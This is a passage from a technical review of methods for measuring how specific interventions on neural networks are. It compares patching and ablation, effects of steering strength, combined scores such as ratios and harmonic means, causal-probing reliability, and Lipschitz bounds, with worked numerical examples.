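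patching changes the margin by β(α_donor − α_receiver)

ablating changes the margin by −β α_receiver

Ablation here means deleting the carrier's term by setting it to zero. Patching measures the contrast between two prompts, while ablation measures the carrier's level on one of them, and the size of one result does not limit the size of the other.

Khemais gives a case with redundant carriers. With two of them, each with weight 1, and the landmark prompts from earlier, a positive margin means "Paris" and a negative one means "Rome":

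| Run | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Rome |
| Louvre prompt, untouched | 1 | 1 | 2 | Paris |
| Colosseum, carrier 1 patched from Louvre | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Paris |
| Colosseum, carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Rome |
| Colosseum, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The carriers behave like the "or" circuit described earlier, so patching either one changes the answer, but ablating only one doesn't. Ablating one doesn't change the answer to the Louvre prompt either. Measured by accuracy, the ablation therefore has no target effect to compare with its off-target effects in a specificity score. It did change the margin, however, by 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the patch.

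Part of this gap comes from using zero as the replacement value. Replacing carrier 1 with its mean over the two prompts, 0.25, moves the margin by 0.75, half as far as the patch, and the answer would still be Rome. In this additive model, the same ratio holds for any carrier and any balanced pair, because the mean lies halfway between the two levels.

Deletion can also have an effect when patching has none. Suppose a carrier adds −3 to the margin on every prompt. Patching it changes nothing, since the donor has the same value. Deleting it raises the margin by 3 and changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", although the carrier holds no information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

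Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small trained transformer that had to look up the value for one key in a list of key–value pairs. One prompt format showed the key itself, and the other showed a substitute that the network first had to translate back. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP block between formats gave a median recovery of 1.043 and flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases, but when the same site was ablated, the network still answered 57 per cent of the receiving prompts correctly. Almost all of its errors came from treating the substitute as the actual key, so the ablation damaged the translation but not the lookup, a fairly specific effect that the patching result alone wouldn't have revealed.

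The exact formulas depend on each carrier's term staying the same when another is deleted. In a real transformer, an MLP block's input includes the attention heads' outputs, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's output. Across 39 ablations in Khemais's trained networks, the simplified model's predictions tended to be less accurate when this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

### How strength changes the result

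Patching and ablation look like all-or-nothing operations, but a researcher can carry out either one partially, by moving the activation a fraction k of the way to its replacement:

new activation = old + k(replacement − old)

At strength k = 0 nothing changes, and k = 1 is the full intervention. Steering, a related method, adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. No multiple counts as the full intervention, so researchers must choose the strength.

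Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied when a language model follows text in its prompt that contradicts a fact it has memorised. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they computed a steering direction by taking the average activation on questions where the model followed the prompt and subtracting the average on questions where it followed its memory. They then added this direction at layer 21 of 28 at several strengths, with random directions of the same length as a control. Without steering, the model followed the prompt on 46.7 per cent of 137 test questions.

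| Strength | Follows the prompt | KL divergence | KL, random direction | Gain per unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 | 0.041 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 | 0.181 | 0.31 |

The last column shows the gain over 46.7 per cent, as a proportion, divided by the KL divergence. This ratio falls by more than three-quarters between strengths 20 and 40, even though the direction is the same at every strength. It falls because the target effect levels off (58.4 and 56.2 per cent differ by only three questions) while the KL divergence keeps growing.

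As strength rose from 10 to 40, KL rose from 0.019 to 0.303 for the chosen direction and from 0.011 to 0.181 for random ones. Each doubling of the chosen direction's strength multiplied KL by almost exactly four. Small changes should produce this pattern, because KL is at its minimum when nothing changes and so grows with the square of the strength at first. A target effect usually grows in proportion to the strength at first, so dividing it by KL gives weaker interventions a higher score. A researcher could therefore make almost any direction with a real target effect look specific by using a low enough strength.

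The comparison with random directions is more stable. At every strength, the chosen direction produced between 1.7 and 1.9 times as much KL as the random ones. Some of that excess is the intended change rather than an off-target effect, since the random directions left the target rate flat at about 45 per cent.

The result of a control task can also depend on the steering strength. When the prompt contained no text to follow, the unsteered model recalled 31.6 per cent of the facts. Recall stayed between 31.2 and 32.4 per cent at strengths up to 25, but fell to 29.8 per cent at 30 and 28.2 per cent at 40. Steering would therefore appear to leave memory intact if it were tested only at strength 20, but to harm it somewhat if it were tested only at 40.

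A curve over several strengths shows all of this if every point uses the same questions. Gupta and Gupta initially left out questions on which the steered model gave neither the prompt's answer nor the memorised one. Steering changed the number of such questions, so it also changed the test set. Keeping the set fixed changed one estimated effect from −0.040 to −0.162 and removed a false bump from the curve.

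Strengths on the horizontal axis are easier to interpret as a fraction of the activation vector's average length, because a push of 20 is about 19 per cent of that length in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 75 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. Marking where the intervention leaves the range of natural activations also helps, since results beyond that range are harder to interpret. In the true-or-false experiments, the response was linear only up to a full swap.

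Enlarging an ablation can reverse which task it appears to be specific to. In one of Khemais's networks, ablating a single attention head made the network translate keys on 93 per cent of the inputs that needed no translation, while it still correctly answered 96.3 per cent of the inputs that did. Ablating the MLP in the same block as well made the network fail to translate on 97.7 per cent of the inputs that needed it, while it correctly answered 99.7 per cent of the others.

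### Comparing methods at equal target effect

Because strength matters so much, comparing two methods at the same strength isn't fair. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B with features from several kinds of sparse autoencoder. They measured damage as the steered model's perplexity divided by the original model's. When they doubled the strength from 10 to 20, this ratio grew by a factor of 1.60 with their own method and 4.34 with TopK, a standard method. These factors show how quickly the damage grows, but not how much damage each method does for a given benefit. With invented numbers, if one method's ratio rose from 3.0 to 4.8 (a factor of 1.6) and another's rose from 1.1 to 4.8 (about 4.4), the second method would do far less damage at the lower strength and the same amount at the higher one.

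Comparing methods at the strengths where they achieve the same target effect is better than comparing them at equal strength. Suppose that at strength 10, method A raises the target rate by 5 percentage points with a KL of 0.02, and method B raises it by 10 points with a KL of 0.05. A looks less disruptive. But if A needs strength 20 to reach 10 points, and its KL is then 0.08, B is more specific at that effect size.

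The researcher runs each method at a range of strengths, chooses a few levels of target effect, and interpolates to find the off-target effects at each level. The ranking of methods may differ between levels, which is a reason to report more than one. If a method never reaches a level, the researcher should report the largest target effect it achieved rather than extrapolate. Random directions usually can't reach any useful level, so the researcher has to match them to the tested direction by size instead, as Gupta and Gupta did.

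## Turning the measurements into a score

An intervention yields at least two measurements, the target effect and the off-target effect, which researchers often want to combine into one score. Common formulas for doing so can rank the same two interventions in opposite orders.

Suppose replacing the whole input with the source prompt moves the target output by 5 logits. Patching one part of the network (intervention A) moves the target by 4 logits and each of two off-target outputs by 0.2. Patching a different part (intervention B) moves the target by 1 logit and each off-target output by 0.01. In the table, T is the target change, O is the average off-target change, and F is the 5-logit change from replacing the whole input.

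| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | T / O | 20 | 100 |
| Difference | T − O | 3.8 | 0.99 |
| Difference of relative changes | T/F − O/F | 0.76 | 0.198 |
| Harmonic mean | 2CS / (C + S), with C = T/F and S = 1 − O/F | 0.87 | 0.33 |

In the last row, C is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and S is 0.96 for A and 0.998 for B.

B has the higher ratio because it changes the off-target outputs very little for each logit of target change. A has the higher score in every other row because it produces most of the full swap's effect. B is better evidence that a part carries little besides the concept, but it is poor evidence that the part carries most of what the network uses to choose the answer, because it produces only a fifth of the effect.

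The formulas can disagree only when the intervention with the larger target effect also has the larger off-target effect. If A had moved the off-target outputs by 0.005, it would have scored higher on all four. When the formulas disagree, the researcher has to decide how much off-target change to accept in exchange for a larger target effect. In the plain difference, one logit of off-target change cancels one logit of target change. A researcher who thinks side effects matter more could use T − λO instead, with λ above 1. A and B would tie at a λ of about 16.

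Before choosing a formula, it helps to test B at a higher strength. If both of its effects grew in proportion to strength, quadrupling the strength would move the target by 4 and the off-target outputs by 0.04, and B would beat A on every score. Even if the off-target change grew with the square of the strength, it would reach only 0.16, still less than A's. But if B's target effect levelled off at 2 logits, B could not replace A at any strength.

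### A ratio for visual features

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used a ratio to study features in DINOv3, an image model. The model cuts an image into patches, keeps a vector for each patch, and gathers information from these vectors into one summary vector. The researchers trained one SAE on the patch vectors and another, with 4,096 features, on the summary vectors.

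To change a feature of the summary vector, they edited the patch vectors, used a decoder to turn the result back into an image, and ran that image through the model again. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the target feature| / average |change in the other summary features|

A value of 1 means the target feature moved no more than the average other feature. The baseline for each change was an unedited image that had been through the same decoder, so the decoder's own errors didn't count as side effects.

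They compared two ways of choosing the direction of the edit. Dense steering follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the patch vectors raises the target feature fastest. Their method builds a direction from a limited number of patch features that are active in the image and influence the target. They tested each of 128 summary features on five photographs of birds. Their method was more selective than dense steering once it combined more than about 32 patch features. It was also more selective at strengths where both methods had roughly the same effect on the target, which is the fairer comparison. Another direction, the difference between the average activations on images where the feature was strong and images where it was weak, had a selectivity close to 1.

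The ratio also depended on the sign of the edit. Edits that lowered the target feature became more selective as their strength increased, while edits that raised it became less selective. A ratio measured at one strength and in one direction therefore can't be assumed to hold at other strengths or in the other direction.

The absolute value in the numerator also hides the direction of the target change. At one of the higher strengths, dense steering raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the model, but after decoding the feature was 18.5 lower than in the unedited image. The formula counts this as a target change of 18.5, so an edit that did the opposite of what the researcher intended still increases the score. Gu and colleagues report direction separately, and found that their method moved the summary feature in the intended direction in 87.0 per cent of cases. A simple fix is to keep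 the sign of the target change and use absolute values only for the off-target changes.

### A difference of relative drops for retrieval heads

The difference between the target and control effects is only meaningful if both are on the same scale. They often aren't in ablation studies, because the target and control tasks have different metrics and the intact model does better on some tasks than on others. Dividing each drop in performance by the intact model's performance on that task puts both effects on a common scale.

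Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used this approach on retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch information from the prompt. They wanted the heads that do this when the answer requires some inference, such as working out who has been to Paris from a long text that only mentions that Yuki lives by the Eiffel Tower. For each head, they measured how much it adds to the correct answer's logit from the position of the relevant fact, and subtracted what it adds from an equally long stretch of the other text. They then ablated the top k heads and computed a Dissociation Score:

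DS(k) = [R₀ − R(k)] / R₀ − [P₀ − P(k)] / P₀

R is the model's score on the retrieval questions, which measures the overlap between its answer and the reference. P is its average accuracy on three tasks that require no retrieval: matching cities to countries, popular trivia, and adding or subtracting two numbers. The subscript 0 marks the intact model. A DS of 1 means the ablation destroyed retrieval without lowering accuracy on the other tasks.

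In all six models that Gema and colleagues tested, their ranking had a higher peak DS than any rival ranking. In Qwen3-8B, ablating their top 50 heads reduced the retrieval score from 0.401 to 0.000, a relative drop of 1. Ablating heads chosen by the strongest rival ranking reduced it to 0.292, a relative drop of 0.27, so the DS of that ablation can't exceed 0.27 unless performance on the control tasks improved. Ablating random heads never reduced the retrieval score below 0.358, so the corresponding limit for random heads is 0.11.

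The peak is the highest DS over several values of k. Taking the highest of several noisy scores overstates the result, so it would be safer to choose k on one set of questions and measure DS on another. The result also depends on the control task. In five of the six models, the same ablations also impaired literal retrieval, which is copying an answer that appears word for word in the text. DS would therefore have been lower with literal retrieval as the control, although performance on the inference questions fell faster in every model.

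A difference can also be ambiguous, because DS is 0 both when the ablation does nothing and when it destroys every task completely. When Gema and colleagues ablated the lowest-ranked heads, DS stayed near zero because the ablation did little harm to either retrieval or accuracy, but this is clear only from the separate figures for each.

An improvement on the control tasks can also make up for a weak target effect. A relative drop of 0.8 in retrieval and a 20 per cent gain in control accuracy give a DS of 1.0, the same as a perfect result. Replacing the control drop with its absolute value would prevent this. The specificity gap that some researchers report for circuits is also a difference, so it can be inflated in the same way.

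### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used a harmonic mean to combine target and off-target effects in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They studied causal probing, in which a researcher trains a probe to read a property from a network's activations, uses the probe to alter that property in an activation, and runs the rest of the network on the result. They wanted to know whether the alteration had worked before interpreting the network's output.

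They tested this with validation probes, separate classifiers trained on different data. Each gives a probability for every possible value of a property. The scores compare these probabilities using total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. d is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

completeness = 1 − d(after, goal)

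selectivity = 1 − d(after, before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Completeness uses the probe for the target property. If the intervention is meant to set the property to a new value, the goal distribution puts all the probability on that value. If it is meant to remove the property, the goal distribution gives each of the property's k values equal probability, and d is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity uses the probe for a property that should stay the same, and m is the largest possible distance from the original distribution.

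In an example with invented numbers, a researcher alters the activation for the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door" so that the subject reads as plural. The validation probe now gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The nearer noun, "keys", should still read as plural, but its probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75 and reliability is 0.82.

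The harmonic mean prevents a high score on one part from making up for a very low score on the other. An intervention that does nothing has a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1. The ordinary average of these two scores is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on sentences like this one in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. These are the results for four of them in the last layer, each at its most reliable strength:

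| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of linear classifiers' boundaries | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Removes a small subspace that predicts the property | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

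FGSM and INLP have fairly similar reliability for opposite reasons. FGSM changes the subject's number but also disturbs the other noun's, while INLP leaves the other noun's number mostly intact but removes little of the subject's. The last column alone doesn't show this difference.

Beyond a certain strength, every method became less selective, and its reliability levelled off or declined. More reliable interventions generally did more harm to BERT's choice of verb, mainly because they were more complete. But the gradient-based methods did the most harm at strengths above their most reliable setting, where they were much less selective. A large change in the model's output is therefore a bad reason to choose a particular strength.

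These scores depend on the accuracy of the validation probes. AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, but AlterRep scored far higher on completeness. Canby and colleagues suggest that this may be because no real English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. INLP removes the number, which creates an activation unlike any in the validation probe's training data, so INLP's low completeness may partly be the probe's error. Even on unaltered activations, the probe for the nearer noun was right only 88.4 per cent of the time.

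Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) report the trade-off in both versions of their paper, but the ranking of methods is less settled. In the 2024 version, the gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. In the published version, they conclude that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

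*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It compares a new method, HDMI, with AlterRep and two gradient-based methods, and reports perfect completeness for HDMI and higher reliability than the other methods on most test suites. When completeness is 1, reliability is 2S / (1 + S), where S is selectivity. A selectivity of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67, so the reliability score can make a method look more selective than it is.

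"Selectivity" also means different things in different papers. Hewitt and Liang define it as the difference between two accuracies, Gu and colleagues as a ratio with no upper limit, and Canby and colleagues as a score from 0 to 1. *RAVEL* uses its own pair of scores, in a framework for patching that Canby and colleagues consider broadly analogous.

### The choice of scale

The harmonic mean for A and B depends on the divisor used for the off-target changes. The calculation divided them by 5 logits, the amount by which the full swap moves the *target*. Canby and colleagues instead divide by the largest change possible in the off-target property itself. The closest equivalent here is the amount by which the full swap moves the off-target outputs.

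Suppose the full swap's off-target change is only 0.25 logits, while the measurements for A and B stay the same. A's off-target change of 0.2 logits is then 80 per cent of the full swap's, so its S falls from 0.96 to 0.2 and its harmonic mean from 0.87 to 0.32. B's S is 0.96 and its harmonic mean is still 0.33, which is now slightly higher than A's. The difference of relative changes is now also higher for B (0.16) than for A (0).

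It is reasonable to divide by 5 to compare the off-target change with the change in the target, or by 0.25 to check whether the patch carried over off-target information. The second scale reflects the fact that A transferred 80 per cent of the source prompt's effect on both the target and the off-target outputs. The score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which scale it uses.

### How ratios go wrong

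The most obvious problem with a ratio is that it becomes unreliable when the denominator is near zero. If the off-target measurements for A and B could each be wrong by 0.01, A's ratio is somewhere between 19 and 21, while B's measured ratio of 100 could really be anywhere from 50 to infinity.

Some researchers would add a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio finite, but the choice of constant can determine whether A or B scores higher. Adding 0.05 gives A a score of 16 and B a score of 16.7, while adding 0.1 gives them 13.3 and 9.1. It is more honest to report a lower limit on the ratio, calculated by dividing by the upper end of the off-target effect's confidence interval.

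Averaging ratios over prompts makes this problem worse. Suppose an intervention moves the target output by 4 logits on each of two prompts, and the off-target output by 0.2 on one and 0.001 on the other. The ratios are 20 and 4,000. Their average is 2,010, almost all of it from the prompt with the tiny denominator. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 8 / 0.201, or about 40.

When the two effects come from different measures, their ratio depends on the units. Suppose a patch moves the target by 4 logits and causes a KL divergence of 0.02 nats on unrelated text. The ratio is 200, but it would be 139 if the researcher computed the same divergence with base-2 logarithms. Neither number is comparable with A's 20, which is logits divided by logits.

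Effects in the same unit may still not be comparable. SAE features, for instance, differ widely in their typical activations. Among eight patch features that Gu and colleagues list for one target, average activations range from about 11 to 340, so a change of 10 would be large for one feature and trivial for another. Dividing each feature's change by its usual variation across inputs would make the changes comparable.

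Raw logits can also show a false side effect, because adding 0.2 to every logit changes the logits without changing any probabilities. Logit differences and log-probabilities are unaffected by such a shift.

Signed effects can cancel when averaged. If A raised one off-target output by 0.2 and lowered the other by 0.2, the average would be zero and A would appear to have no side effects. The same can happen across prompts if an ablation raises an output on half of them and lowers it on the rest. Taking the absolute change for each output on each prompt before averaging prevents this, but it also stops random fluctuations from cancelling. Running the same procedure with the intervention switched off, as Gu and colleagues did with their unedited images, shows how much of the average is noise.

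An average can also hide one large side effect. If A moved one off-target output by 0.4 and the other not at all, its ratio would still be 20. The problem gets worse as more outputs are averaged. The summary SAE in Gu and colleagues' study has 4,095 features besides the target. If the target moved by 10 and all the others moved by 1, the selectivity would be 10. If one of the others also moved by 10, the selectivity would be 9.98, even though the edit had changed that feature as much as the target.

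The Dissociation Score (DS) averages accuracy over only three control tasks, but it does so before computing the relative drop, so tasks the model is bad at count for less. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.95 on cities, 0.30 on trivia and 0.95 on arithmetic. An ablation that destroys retrieval, reduces trivia accuracy to zero and leaves the other two tasks unchanged would lower the average from 0.73 to 0.63. That is a relative drop of 14 per cent, so the DS would still be 0.86. Computing a separate DS for each task would give 1, 0 and 1, which would show the damage to trivia.

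Reporting the largest off-target change alongside the average solves most of this problem. With thousands of outputs, one will change a lot by chance, so a high percentile such as the 99th may be more stable, as long as the researcher also examines the changes above it.

Most importantly, a paper should print the numerator and the denominator as well as the score. For A and B, with the same possible error of 0.01 as before, this takes only a few lines:

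| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Target change (full swap: +5) | +4 | +1 |
| Average absolute off-target change | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Largest off-target change | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Upper limit on the average | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Ratio, lower limit | 19 | 50 |

Unlike "20 against 100", this table lets a reader compute any of the other scores, apply a different scale, or see that B has almost no effect.

### Specificity measured in bits

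The mutual information that Griffiths and co-workers propose as a measure in *Measuring Causal Specificity* has no off-target term at all. It is the uncertainty about the effect minus what remains once the experimenter reveals the setting of the cause:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Griffiths and co-workers used it to compare coding DNA with other factors in a simple model of how cells produce mRNA. They measured how finely each factor controls the product, rather than what else it disturbs.

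For a network, the settings could be patches from landmarks in four equally common cities. If the model always names the source landmark's city, knowing the patch removes all uncertainty about the answer, and the measure is 2 bits. If the model names that city 80 per cent of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other three, the measure drops to 0.96 bits. A component that, like the radio's power switch, moves the model between only two answers can't score more than 1 bit.

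This score doesn't show whether the patch is specific in the sense the ratio measures. The component would still score 2 bits if every patch also made the model's output ungrammatical. Computing the mutual information between the patch and an off-target output doesn't fully solve this. If every patch makes the model answer "7" to every sum, knowing the source city doesn't help you predict the answer, so the mutual information is zero even though the patches have ruined the model's arithmetic.

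The measure also doesn't check whether the effect is the one the hypothesis predicts. If patches from Paris always produced "Rome" and patches from Rome always produced "Paris", with Moscow and Berlin swapped in the same way, the measure would still be 2 bits and Bourrat's variation of information would be zero, its best possible value, but IIA would be 0.

The size of an effect matters only if it changes which outcome occurs. Suppose the original answer is 3 logits ahead of the alternative, the target output is the gap between them, and the researcher intervenes on a random half of the runs. A's 4-logit effect is large enough to change the answer, but B's 1-logit effect is not. If the researcher records only the answer, A scores 1 bit and B scores 0. If the researcher records the exact logit gap, and nothing else varies, both score 1 bit, because even B's small shift is enough to tell whether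 the intervention took place.

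## Bounding off-target change from the network's smoothness

All the scores so far depend on off-target outputs that a researcher chose and measured. A researcher can also use the network's smoothness to bound an off-target change without measuring it. If an output changes only slowly as an activation changes, a small intervention can't have changed the output much.

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives the examples of tanh, which has a constant of 1 because its steepest slope is 1, and the exponential function, which has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit.

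### From smoothness to a guaranteed ratio

An intervention changes an activation from h to h + δ, where δ has length d (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If an off-target output o has Lipschitz constant L, then

|o(h + δ) − o(h)| ≤ L d

The researcher still measures the target change, t. Dividing t by the largest possible off-target change gives a lower limit on the ratio score:

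target change / off-target change ≥ t / (L d)

With d = 2, t = 4 logits and L = 0.5, the off-target output moved by at most 1 logit, so the ratio is at least 4.

Nobody seems to have published a Lipschitz bound on a specificity ratio. The bound given here follows directly from the definition, so it is mathematically sound, but no experiments have shown how useful it is.

L has to be a constant for the off-target output alone. A constant for the whole vector of logits would cover the target logit too, so t could never exceed L d and the guaranteed ratio could never exceed 1. In the example, the target moved by 2 logits per unit of length, so to guarantee a ratio of 4, the researcher has to show that the off-target output can't move by more than 0.5 logits per unit of length.

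The replacement value also matters, because it determines d. The earlier neuron's activation is 9 for Paris and 11 for Rome. Setting it to 10 moves it by 1, while setting it to 0 moves it by 9 or 11, so the limit on the off-target change is 9 or 11 times higher. This is only an upper limit, so zero ablation may not actually do that much more damage.

### Constants for a whole network

The simplest way to get a constant for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. Kim and colleagues explain that the constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, and that common nonlinear functions such as ReLU have a constant of 1. A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of the part it adds.

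If twelve layers lie between the intervention and the output, and each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the product is L = 2¹² = 4096. With d = 2 and t = 4, the off-target output could have moved by up to 8,192 logits. The guaranteed ratio is then about 0.0005, which is too low to be useful.

The product is so large because it multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change. In a real network, one layer may shrink what the previous layer stretched. For example, the odd layers might double the first coordinate and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product for twelve layers is again 4096. But each even layer undoes the odd layer before it, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true constant is 1. Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, so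 no known method can do it efficiently in general.

Training a network to be smooth doesn't solve the problem either. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a transformer with 145 million parameters that reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text when its Lipschitz constant had to stay below 10. Matching the 39.4 per cent accuracy of an ordinary model required raising the upper bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but we can only use the bound to guarantee a ratio. Even L = 10 would guarantee a ratio of only 0.2 in the example.

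Standard attention doesn't have a finite constant at all if its inputs can be any size, as Kim and colleagues proved. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its inputs, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. The simplest case has three positions that each hold one number, 0, c and −c, and the products of these numbers determine the weights. The first position's product with every position is 0, so it weights them all equally and outputs their average. Moving its number slightly away from 0 shifts weight towards c or −c. The further apart those two are, the faster the output moves, and the slope is

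(2c² + 1) / 3

This is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

If the inputs have a maximum size, the constant is finite but depends on that maximum. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for attention grows with both the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. Transformers normalise the residual stream before attention, which limits the size of the inputs. However, normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so it greatly magnifies changes to vectors close to zero. Kim and colleagues designed a form of attention with a finite constant, based on distances instead of products, but this doesn't help with studying an existing model.

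### Why sampling gives no guarantee

The inequality only has to hold between the original activation and the new one, so a local constant is enough. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) defines a local constant as the largest norm, over a chosen region, of the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's slope with respect to each input. When there is only one output, this norm is the length of the gradient. For one intervention on one prompt, the region can be the line segment from h to h + δ. A local constant as low as 0.5 is plausible on that segment even if the global constant is enormous.

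The guarantee needs an upper limit on the local constant, which is difficult to get because the limit must hold everywhere on the line. A researcher can compute the gradient at several points and take the greatest length, but this gives only a lower limit. For instance, the slope might be 0.5 along 1.9 units of the line but 20 along the other 0.1, where an attention head switches from one position to another. The output could then move by 0.5 × 1.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.95 logits, and the ratio could be as low as 1.4. A researcher who sampled only outside the steep stretch would have claimed a ratio of at least 4.

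Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how often an estimate of this kind fails. They needed a constant for how quickly the curvature of an output changes during a patch, and estimated it from three points on the line. The resulting bound held for 82 per cent of the component–prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, so it is informative but not a true bound, which would hold for every pair. It was also loose, by a median factor of 3.4 in GPT-2 and 7.6 in Gemma-2-2B.

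Running a single patch and reading the off-target outputs is much simpler than bounding their change. A bound is only worth the effort if it covers interventions or prompts that nobody has run. Covering them requires a larger region, where the constant will usually be higher.

### Using the gradient and the curvature

The basic bound assumes that δ points in the direction to which the off-target output is most sensitive. The gradient g at the starting point shows how sensitive the output is to this particular δ. If the output were exactly linear, it would change by g·δ, and a second term covers the departure from linearity:

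|o(h + δ) − o(h)| ≤ |g·δ| + ½ C d²

C is the largest curvature of the output along the line, measured as the absolute value of the output's second derivative in the direction of δ. If g·δ is 0.1 and C is 0.2, the limit on the off-target change is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 logits. This makes the guaranteed ratio 8, twice the ratio from the basic bound.

The curvature term makes up most of the limit and grows with the square of the length. For the next table, we assume that the target change is proportional to the length and C stays at 0.2.

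| Length d | Target change | Gradient term | Curvature term | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

Weaker interventions get better values, as they do with the gain per unit of KL divergence. If L = 0.5 still holds along the longer line, the basic bound guarantees 4 at every length, so it is the better of the two bounds once d exceeds 4.5.

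Zhang and Wang use the same expansion to study attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of a patch as g·δ. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components, so the researcher doesn't have to patch each one. Zhang and Wang split the shortcut's error into a curvature term and a remainder:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder, where |remainder| ≤ L₃ d³ / 6

H is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point, and L₃ limits how quickly those derivatives can change. They estimated L₃ from three points. They studied the output that the patch is meant to change, but the algebra works for any single output, including an off-target one. Computing the curvature term takes about three times as long as a backward pass.

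The researcher has to compute C through the rest of the network, because the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is a poor estimate of it. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three model families and found that the curvature of the full network was between 2 and 66 times the local value, with almost no correlation between them (r = 0.04). Using the local value to correct the estimates produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) likewise attributes the curvature in steering mainly to the layers after the intervention, rather than to the behaviour that the researcher wants to produce. Sampling C through the rest of the network has the same weakness as sampling L.

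### Ablating one direction before a linear readout

If an output is a linear function of the activation, its curvature is zero and the change can be calculated exactly. Let the output be w·h + b, and let u be a direction of length 1. Ablating u at strength s means replacing h with

h − s(h·u)u

At s = 1 this removes everything that h has along u. Substituting it into the output gives

change in output = −s (h·u)(w·u)

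The term h·u is how much of the direction u the activation contains, and w·u is how strongly the output depends on that direction. Let h·u be 2 and w·u be 2 for the target output and 0.05 for the off-target one. At full strength, the activation moves by 2, the target output by 4 and the off-target output by 0.1, so the ratio is exactly 40. The gradient term is the same as in the last example, where the possible curvature reduced the guaranteed ratio to 8.

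The target change and the off-target change both contain the factors s and h·u, which cancel in the ratio. For two linear outputs on the same prompt, specificity therefore depends only on how strongly each output depends on u, and changing the strength s has no effect.

Language models normalise the residual stream just before they compute the logits, so the last step isn't quite linear. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, derive an exact result for RMSNorm, a common kind of normalisation that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

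length of the logit change = |s| √n |cos(h, u)| ‖f‖

h has n entries, and f contains the effect of u on each token's logit. The formula measures the change after dividing out a factor that rescales all the logits equally. It uses the cosine of the angle between h and u instead of h·u because normalisation removes the length of h.

This allows a comparison between prompts. If the cosine is 0.4 on landmark prompts and 0.05 on arithmetic prompts, the ablation changes the logits eight times as much on the landmark prompts at any strength s, because doubling s doubles both changes. Some behaviours may have only a small cosine with every direction that does not affect the arithmetic prompts. Ablating one of those directions would then have little effect on the behaviour even at full strength, and ablating a direction that overlaps with arithmetic would cause side effects that grow in proportion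 to the target effect.

### How much of the effect the gradient captures

Gradient estimates should be most accurate at the output of the last layer, where only the normalisation and the linear readout follow. Taking the gradient halfway between the original activation and its replacement, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) do in *Whose Effect Is It?*, makes the second-order errors cancel. The paper uses the same approximation to show that the effects of orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole.

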